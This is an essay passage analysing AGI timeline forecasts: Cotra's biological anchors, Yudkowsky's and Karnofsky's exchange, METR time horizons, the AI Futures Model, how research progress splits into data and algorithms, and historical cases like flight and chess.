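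The evolution anchor also challenges the claim that no amount of computing could replace the missing idea. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any ideas, so a developer with enough computing could in principle repeat the search. A sceptic can answer that this would take far more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because the developer would have to simulate bodies and environments as well as brains, or that nobody will be able to obtain even that much. Both answers are reasonable, but they concede that enough computing could replace the idea and object only that the amount needed is too large.

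### Why Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner

Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra was the one he had made to Moravec. The date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing AGI needs at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is available computing, K is knowledge and R is the requirement. Forecasters have a good graph of C. Yudkowsky argued that they have no graph of K and know almost nothing about R. The brain provides one value, for a process that worked nothing like an AI laboratory. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

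Cotra did account for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms steadily halve the computing power needed, every two or three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. If better algorithms did no more than this, researchers using the methods available before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its computing power. Researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power that DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He found neither believable. The transformer's growing advantage in later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues supports the general point, since no single halving time can describe an idea whose advantage grows.

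Unlike most people who appeal to missing ideas, Yudkowsky used them to argue that Cotra's date was too late. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the requirement R tends to fall, and they have a strong incentive to find a route that needs less computing than the one in the forecast. Cotra's central route involved training a network of about 300 trillion parameters with about 10 trillion updates. Yudkowsky expected someone to find a method that used computing differently long before anyone could afford this. He thought that if gradient descent, the current way of training networks, was still the method that ended the world, the end would probably come before 2040. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), adds that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on the world ending by 2030, though not entirely seriously.

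Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponent point out a tension in this argument. Yudkowsky also suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, Cotra's compute-heavy route might not work at all. Her date would then be unreliable, but a critic could not say in advance that it was too late. Yudkowsky granted that this objection had "some justice" and split his criticism into two claims: that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that his own view of how research goes implies an earlier one. The essay makes a strong case for the first claim. The second requires an estimate of how quickly new paradigms appear, and Yudkowsky says he knows much less about their timing than about their existence.

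Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra's calculation gives the date when one very wasteful route to transformative AI becomes affordable. By then somebody will have taken that route or a cheaper one, and a forecaster doesn't need to know which. In support, Karnofsky quotes Cotra, who expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when a lack of suitable data or slow testing might hold it up. For dates like 2075 she expected it to understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

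This is a good answer to the complaint that the next paradigm is unknown, but it doesn't help if the wasteful route fails, because then there is no date by which it becomes affordable. Karnofsky recognised that the dispute was over whether that route would work. He thought something not too far from the GPT design, given enough computing and decades of further work, was a strong contender, a view he called "tentative and probably true". Yudkowsky thought the corresponding claim about the exact GPT design was probably false. The bound is therefore only as strong as a forecaster's confidence that no new idea is strictly necessary. In Cotra's table, that confidence was 90%.

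Since then, developers have taken models built on the GPT design far past GPT-4, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess about where they would stop. This isn't a clean test of his guess, because he had the training methods of 2021 in mind and companies have since added reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. Alexander thinks that, as of 2026, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has happened. But Yudkowsky had in effect argued that AGI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first possibility is turning out to be right.

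### Does the method have a good record?

Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project hold almost opposite views of Moravec's forecast. Yudkowsky thinks the estimate of the brain's computing power was nearly irrelevant to the date of AGI, and that the correct answer at the time was "I don't know". The AI Futures Project says that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a "surprisingly good track record", and singles out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. Karnofsky also found Moravec's forecast impressive for its time.

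The AI Futures Project compares the dates with what other people at the time would probably have said, presumably "much later" or "never". If AGI arrives in about 2030, Moravec's first date will have been twenty years early and his second ten years late, while Kurzweil and Legg will have been nearly right three decades in advance. Yudkowsky instead asks whether the reasoning worked, and Moravec's did not, because the computing power became available without AGI following.

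A forecast can also come close for reasons unrelated to its method. Yudkowsky cites the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years away, whenever they are asked. Anyone who keeps giving that answer will eventually be right. Cotra's date of 2050 was exactly thirty years away at the time of her forecast, Kurzweil's and Legg's dates were a little under thirty years away, and Moravec's first date was 22 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit Platt's rule only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been the right answer for a few decades. Both explanations fit the few forecasts that people remember, so the record only weakly supports the method. It does suggest that leaving out the missing idea threw these forecasts off by decades rather than centuries.

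### What six years did to the numbers

Alexander's retrospective finds that Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which had little to do with the anchors. He reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while he says Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, assumed 3.6-fold. The 10.7 figure is the product of 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress. Cotra came fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a fivefold gain and the second to more than 700-fold.

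Cotra had taken the rate mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a system from 2012, with 44 times less computing. That is a halving every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, since nobody can optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her adjustment explains only some of the error, because even a halving every 16 months is an improvement of just 70% a year. Alexander explains the rest by arguing that AlexNet's task was already easy, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more remains to improve.

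The growth rate matters so much because the gap is so large. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which places AGI near the medium-horizon anchor. At a steady growth rate, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor) years. The table also gives the added delay if, without a missing idea, AGI needs a thousand times more compute, or three more orders of magnitude.

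| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross twelve orders | Delay from three more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 30.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 2.9 years |

The first row is there because 3.6 looks too high for Cotra's long-run assumption. The post-2025 rates in Epoch AI's guide combine to only about 2.5 times a year. Growth at that rate from 2020 gives 2050, her median, whereas 3.6 times a year would have given about 2042. She did expect faster growth before 2025, which may account for part of the difference. And 3.6 is also the measured annual growth in training compute alone, so the two figures may have been confused. If 2.5 is closer to her assumption, she underestimated the growth of effective compute by even more than Alexander says.

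At the faster rate, if a sceptic is right about a thousandfold penalty, the date moves from late 2031 to late 2034. That delay matters for planning, but it is far shorter than the twenty-year error Alexander set out to explain. Pushing AGI back by a decade would take a penalty of about ten orders of magnitude. This calculation assumes that growth continues at the same pace, though. If the limits that 80,000 Hours expects cut it back to 2.5 times a year, the same thousandfold penalty would again delay AGI by more than seven years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether developers need the extra computing power before or after growth slows.

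Forecasters can easily count an idea twice in this calculation. Cotra estimated the computing power required with 2020 methods, so her figure already includes the extra computing needed to make up for any idea that nobody had in 2020. Adding three orders of magnitude means claiming that her estimate is too low. When somebody does find the idea, the computing it saves will show up as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who gives the discovery its own date should therefore remove its effect from the expected rate of algorithmic progress, or the forecast will count the same improvement twice.

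If no amount of computing power can substitute for the missing idea, a forecast can't count the idea as an increase in the computing power required. The increase would be infinite, so the forecast would be "never" however fast computing power grows, even if a researcher were about to publish the idea next week. The forecast instead needs a separate estimate of when the idea will be discovered.

Some missing ideas also arrive without changing anything in Cotra's model. Alexander finds two clear changes in the trend of AI progress. The first was a jump in the size of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about. The second came in 2024, when time horizons began to rise faster with the arrival of reasoning models. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count as the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky predicted, and notes that it affected a quantity Cotra was not measuring. Her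 model counts only computing used in training, so it does not account for methods that make better use of computing when an AI answers questions.

The choice of anchor mattered less than its critics had expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-scale model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The anchors can still be tested individually, though only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far. Growth of 10.7 times a year since 2020 takes GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to about 10²⁹ by 2026, measured in terms of 2020 methods. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor and about three orders of magnitude below the median for the short-horizon anchor. AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor looks less likely than before, though Cotra gave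 it only 5%.

Alexander also discusses two critics who had seen the weak point early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two growth rates, one of which Cotra had taken from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because she had used a fixed value for each rate instead of a range. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Anyone who adds a missing idea to such a model should likewise enter a range of penalties, since nobody can know whether an undiscovered idea would cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten or a million.

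### Models that add automated research

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, take their estimate of the computing power AGI needs from the biological anchors and add the effect of AI on AI research. As the AI Futures Project describes both models, the modeller divides software and hardware research into many tasks and sets two thresholds of effective compute, one at which AI can do 20% of the tasks and another at which it can do all of them. As effective compute rises between the two, AI takes over more of the research. The extra effort improves software, which raises effective compute again, though each software improvement is harder to achieve than the last.

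A missing idea that only saves computing can be modelled by raising the upper threshold, as in Cotra's model, or by widening the gap between the two thresholds. Widening the gap suits a sceptic who thinks that AI built with present methods will automate routine coding but have difficulty choosing good research directions. In either case the delay is shorter than in the simple sum, because AI that already does much of the research helps to offset the penalty.

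If the idea is necessary, these models have the same problem as Cotra's. In them, more research effort raises efficiency smoothly, and progress never has to wait for a particular discovery. To represent such an idea, a modeller would have to hold automation below 100% until a separate discovery date. That date could depend on how much research AI is doing, but the modeller would still have to estimate it.

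Davidson's model and GATE both gave earlier dates than Cotra's. The AI Futures Project says Davidson's model originally put AGI in 2040, while Alexander says 2043. With updated figures for computing and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and a recalculation by John Crox that Alexander cites gives 2030. GATE's standard settings give 2034. Nearly all of the shift in Davidson's model came from faster measured growth, and none came from new evidence about whether a necessary idea is missing, because the model has no number that such evidence could change.

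## Where the claim enters a forecast based on measured abilities

A forecaster who doubts that the brain is a good guide to how much computing AGI needs can instead extrapolate from what AI already does. The AI Futures Project did this in its AI Futures Model of December 2025, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised in August 2026. The original model starts from METR's time horizon. Someone who thinks a key idea is missing can change the shape of the horizon's curve, raise the horizon that counts as success, or use judgement to adjust the model's result.

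### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure from 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks first, and the average time of those who succeeded became the task's length. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, the researchers fitted this curve:

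chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon at 80% reliability was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). To turn this into a date, Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one working month, or 167 hours, which is 6.5 doublings above o3's horizon. At 207 days each, those doublings would end in December 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the long-run trend. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

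The 80% interval around the central estimate was only about two years wide, but it accounted for little more than noise in the data and choices about how to fit the data. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work. Those are also the two ways a missing ingredient could make the forecast wrong.

A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of a task's length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes,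 so its successors made some of their fastest gains in this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to interpret a straight line on METR's graph as steady growth in some underlying ability.

The measure also stopped working well just as it became most useful. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

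### From time horizons to automated research

METR's own extrapolation plots horizons against calendar time, which works only if the inputs to AI keep growing as they have. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why the AI Futures Model instead plots them against the logarithm of effective compute. Investment, chip production and research staff cannot keep growing at their present rates into the 2030s, so horizons would then grow more slowly each year. AI that does research could make them grow faster.

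The forecasters next choose a horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder and read off the effective compute needed to reach it. From then on, the model tracks research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher's taste, it counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher. How soon this happens depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is by then, and how quickly it improves. The forecasters estimated this rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

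After that, AI improves itself. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, and no help from more computing or better coding, each doubling in the speed of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. A sceptic who thinks AI will learn to code but not to judge what is worth trying would enter the missing idea here, as slow improvement in taste.

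In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. Their favourite uses coding speed-up, the factor by which AI increases the pace of software engineers at AI companies. If the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, then

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U′ − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

where U is the present speed-up and U′ is the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or the spring of 2028.

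The present speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo was weighing two conflicting estimates. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. The formula gives 33 months with a speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months with a speed-up of 4. Outsiders can't easily settle this. In November, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

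The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of abilities, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue measures ability only indirectly, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing a company spends on serving customers. But revenue and coding speed-up have an advantage over time horizons for detecting a missing ingredient, because engineers only work faster, and customers only keep paying, if AI helps with real work. If models lacked something necessary for real work, these measures should eventually fall behind the test scores.

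### The shape of the curve

Lifland gives 90% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. If the first doubling takes d orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, then an infinite horizon needs only

d ÷ (1 − r)

orders of magnitude. Suppose that doublings now take four months and effective compute grows steadily. With r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With r at 0.99 it takes 33 years, although nobody could tell the two curves apart from the first few doublings. Lifland says that the difficulty of setting this shape may be the method's biggest limitation, along with disagreement about how capable an Automated Coder has to be.

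Lifland's main argument for such a curve is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon has to reach infinity. He adds that moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many more new skills than moving from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects. He says these beliefs are not very sensitive to past data.

A sceptic can accept that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length and still reject the curve, because "eventually" might mean after somebody finds the missing idea. Until then, more effective compute could bring smaller and smaller gains, and the curve would bend the other way. The argument about an infinite horizon shows where the curve must end up, but not that today's methods will follow it there. For that, Lifland needs the separate claim that growth in effective compute, which includes ordinary algorithmic progress, will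 supply whatever is missing.

With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months brought the exponential forecast forward to 2030. So the estimate of the curve's recent slope can change the forecast almost as much as the assumption about its long-run shape.

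Kokotajlo also raised the possibility of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope changes. The curve would then consist of straight stretches, with an occasional switch to a steeper one. A sceptic could similarly have the horizon level off at some length, with a yearly chance that someone finds the missing idea and growth resumes. That yearly chance would represent the objection in the model. It would be hard to estimate, because METR's data show only one clear change of slope in about seven years, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from nearly one a year to less than one a century.

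The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By this rule, the growth of time horizons would probably continue until about 2033 if we count from GPT-2 in 2019, or until about 2029 if we count only the faster growth since 2024.

The speed-up method needs an assumption about shape too. If AI could do a share s of engineers' work instantly and none of the rest, the speed-up could never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − s). A missing ability that affected only a tenth of the work would cap the speed-up at 10, short of the 20 that Kokotajlo's median requires. Early growth would reveal little about the cap, because a speed-up of 2 can rise quickly whether the cap is 10 or 1,000. The forecasters assume that the share of coding AI can do will follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. A ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people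 always do some important coding better, which they consider unrealistic. Expecting AI to do all coding eventually is reasonable, but people who say an ingredient is missing claim that present methods have a lower ceiling.

### The threshold and the final adjustment

A sceptic can also require a longer horizon instead of assuming that the curve bends. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is enough for an Automated Coder or whether it needs 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, which is a little over ten doublings. Requiring it delays the milestone by about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about six years at the older rate of seven months. The delay is shorter if growth is superexponential. Raising the requirement a thousandfold therefore causes only a modest delay, as in the models based on computing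 power.

A higher threshold suits the view that AI needs more of an ability that the tasks already test. It is a poor way to represent the view that AI needs an ability the tasks don't test, because AI could reach any horizon without that ability.

Forecasters adjust for everything else by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and because he suspected that good data would be somewhat harder to come by than the model assumes. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident the milestone would be reached from 2062 to 2085.

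Lifland had made a similar allowance for an earlier model, moving its December 2028 result to 2030, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. That supports making an allowance, but the earlier model's flaws were that it left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug in how it modeled automated research. Nobody had discovered a missing idea. An allowance for "unknown mistakes" covers both programming errors and missing ideas, so a good record doesn't show that the forecaster has given missing ideas the right weight.

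Kokotajlo kept his median in December but widened the range, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He found most arguments about the limits of the current paradigm unimpressive. He took seriously only the two about continual learning and learning from less data, though he doubted that automating AI research needed either ability.

Halstead's adjustment in August implies a rough upper limit on the probability that a key idea is still missing. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030, and Halstead lowered it to 60%. If the whole reduction was for the chance that a necessary idea will still be undiscovered by then, that chance would be about 14%. For 2035, Halstead lowered nearly 90% to 80%, which gives about 11% by the same calculation. These figures are close to the 10% that Cotra gave to the possibility that the methods of 2020 could never be enough. But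 Halstead was also allowing for other unknowns, so the share left for a missing idea must be smaller, unless the range of settings in the model already covers some of that chance.

### Are past breakthroughs already in the trend?

Trend forecasters have a good reason not to adjust much. Researchers made important discoveries during the years the trend covers, so a forecaster who extends it is already predicting more discoveries of the same kind. Subtracting something for undiscovered ideas would be a mistake, because there were undiscovered ideas on every past date too.

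Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which studied translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell as a power law, so that each doubling of the training data removed about the same fraction of the error. The transformer appeared that year but had not yet become the standard design. Researchers later found power laws for transformers too, so the regularity held through a complete change of architecture, as the defence predicts.

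However, a power law can hold while its slope changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues among several studies that found little change in slope between designs, but the slopes differed in their own language experiments. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Someone who had extended the LSTM's smooth curve would have correctly predicted that progress would continue but greatly overestimated how much computing it would take.

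The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a better test, because METR's measure covers the years before and after it. The doubling time of the horizon fell from about seven months to about four. That change is modest compared with the break in trend that a sceptic might expect when researchers find a missing idea, but a forecaster who kept to the seven-month rate would have fallen nine months further behind every year.

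The new slope may not last. Kokotajlo suggested that companies had rapidly increased the computing they used for reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once reinforcement learning made up most of the cost of training, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. But as of September 2026, 80,000 Hours still put the doubling time at about four months.

The trend also covers too little history to support the defence. METR's data begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they can't show what happens to time horizons when researchers replace the underlying design. Reasoning models are the only comparable change of method that clearly affected the trend, and one such change in seven years is weak evidence that others will keep arriving steadily.

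### Bends without breakthroughs

A trend can bend without anyone having found a new idea. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning) of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February as it had from 2022 until then.

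A commenter on the forum LessWrong offered an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). The commenter argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Larger training runs followed quickly because the computing power was already available. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain, but the account is plausible and fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March represented two years of research.

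If that is right, many small improvements can look like a breakthrough when a company releases them together. A large idea can also look like gradual progress, as the transformer's growing advantage suggests. Researchers therefore can't tell much about the size of the ideas behind a curve from its smoothness, and have to measure how much each change contributed.

### What the progress consisted of

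Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the efficiency gains in language models trained between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the change from LSTMs to transformers alone made up 72% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale. They also compared a modern transformer with one without several improvements made since 2017. The modern version was more efficient, but the two improved with scale at almost the same rate. Those later improvements, unlike the transformer itself, did not have an advantage that grew with scale.

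They also show how a single old idea can look like continuous invention on a graph. A company might use the same transformer design every year but spend more on each training run. Its methods would seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, they wouldn't improve at all after the first year.

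A forecaster therefore can't always give algorithmic progress and computing separate growth rates. If companies stop increasing their budgets, some of the measured algorithmic progress will stop too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees in principle but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, and an old idea's advantage barely grows in that time. That answers the worry about LSTMs if companies do measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

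Data may matter more than any of these designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, measured the two effects separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models with combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

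The improvements in data were mostly better ways of filtering web pages. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were training a separate program to predict which text would improve a model. These improvements don't seem to have come from any single insight on the scale of the transformer.

The two gains also overlapped. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. Their improvements gave a factor of 7.9 when combined, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. A forecaster who estimates a growth rate by multiplying separately measured improvements will probably set it too high.

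Patel and Han's largest models used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and the researchers give good reasons why recipes may matter more at full scale. Many inventions of this period prevented failures or saved memory, which made large training runs possible but doesn't show up as efficiency in a small model. Large models may also have enough capacity to learn from text that would be wasted on small ones. So the ratio of 12 to 3.7 might not hold for the models that companies sell. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han say has brought much of the progress of the last two years.

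The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Gundlach and colleagues started in 2012, so they include the transformer, while Patel and Han started with GPT-2. Together, the studies describe one very large design change followed by years of better data and many smaller improvements. Epoch AI suggests that "algorithmic progress" may therefore be the wrong name for this progress.

This weakens the argument that trends already contain breakthroughs, because the recent trend contains so few. We can't infer from its smoothness that another idea as important as the transformer will arrive in time to continue it. But the scarcity of breakthroughs also supports a different and perhaps better argument for extrapolating the trend. If AI went from GPT-2 to proving famous conjectures with only one or two major new ideas, then much ability can come from improving and enlarging what already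 exists, and sceptics have to explain why the remaining abilities won't come the same way.

One possible reason is that good data might run out. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's study are selections from the same web archive, and researchers can only filter a fixed archive so many times. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, an essay by Beren, argues that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is mostly better data. The person who shared it on a forum expects a slowdown when data runs out between 2028 and 2031, if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Patel and Han did not test AI-written text, which could extend the supply, and say they have no particular reason to expect a shortage. Still, if better data has been the main source of progress in pretraining, Lifland makes a small allowance for one of the most important assumptions in the model.

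### What the tests leave out

Even a trend that continues perfectly covers only the abilities its tests measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A forecaster who watched only the loss would not have seen that GPT-4o lacked reasoning or that o3 had gained it.

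METR's tasks test much more than this, but they leave out some of the abilities that sceptics care about most. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. The people whose times set the task lengths were also new to each task. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Much of the maintainers' advantage presumably came from what they had learned on the job. The time horizon therefore compares AI with people who haven't had a chance to use continual learning, which is one of the leading candidates for the missing ingredient.

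A horizon can also hide failures that have little to do with length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. If length were all that mattered, it should have succeeded about half the time on each. Some of the tasks it always failed may have needed an ability it lacked, or they may just have been harder than their length suggests.

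Kwa and colleagues looked for a problem of this kind by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but it improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. The evidence is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole.

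The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though their exponential gains on tasks with checkable answers continued. One set of results can't show whether models' judgement is improving slowly, improving quickly from a low level, or not improving, so forecasters will need several more rounds of testing to estimate a trend.

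Patel argues that a breakthrough would be hard to miss, since intelligence is general and a better way of learning helps with many things at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. This is a good reason to expect existing tests to show when a missing idea has been found, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether one is missing now, because scores can rise for years on tests that don't require it. Patel also suggests tests that don't depend on any one paradigm, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That is much closer to what sceptics say present systems can't do.

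## Past cases in which a missing idea came early, late or not at all

Forecasters can't tell from test scores whether AI still lacks a key idea, so they also look at history. People have said that many earlier technologies, and earlier stages of AI, lacked something essential, and in some of those cases we now know whether they were right. The last column of the table is the most open to dispute.

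| Case | Said to be missing | Date expected | What arrived | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered flight | Balance and steering (Wilbur Wright, 1901) | About 1951 | First flights, 1903 | Ideas |
| Nuclear chain reaction | An element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs (Leo Szilard, 1933) | None | Fission, 1938; reactor, 1942 | A discovery, then materials |
| Controlled fusion | A method of control (Homi Bhabha, 1955) | By 1975 | Net energy from one experiment, 2022 | Ideas, equipment and money |
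| Chess | Recognising patterns (John McCarthy, 1974) | 1967 (Herbert Simon, 1957) | Computer beats world champion, 1997 | Equipment |
| Go | Judging parts of a position (McCarthy, 1974) | About 2024 (Rémi Coulom, 2014) | Computer beats a top professional, 2016 | Ideas and equipment |
| Neural networks | A way to train several layers (Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969) | None | Method, 1986; wide success, 2012 | Ideas, then data and hardware |
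| Transformer | A better way to handle long sequences (many researchers by 2015) | None | 2017 | An idea |
| Self-driving cars | Rules for reading traffic (Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004) | By 2017 (Sergey Brin, 2012) | Driverless public service, 2020 | Reliability |

### Flight

Wilbur Wright told the Aéro Club de France in November 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated that season, but they flew two years later.

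Wilbur Wright's view of what was missing is better documented than the date he predicted. In September 1901 he told engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build good enough wings and light enough engines, but not how to balance and steer. The brothers then tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and in 1902 they flew a glider whose pilot could twist the wings and turn the rudder together. That solved most of the control problem, and they added an engine the following year.

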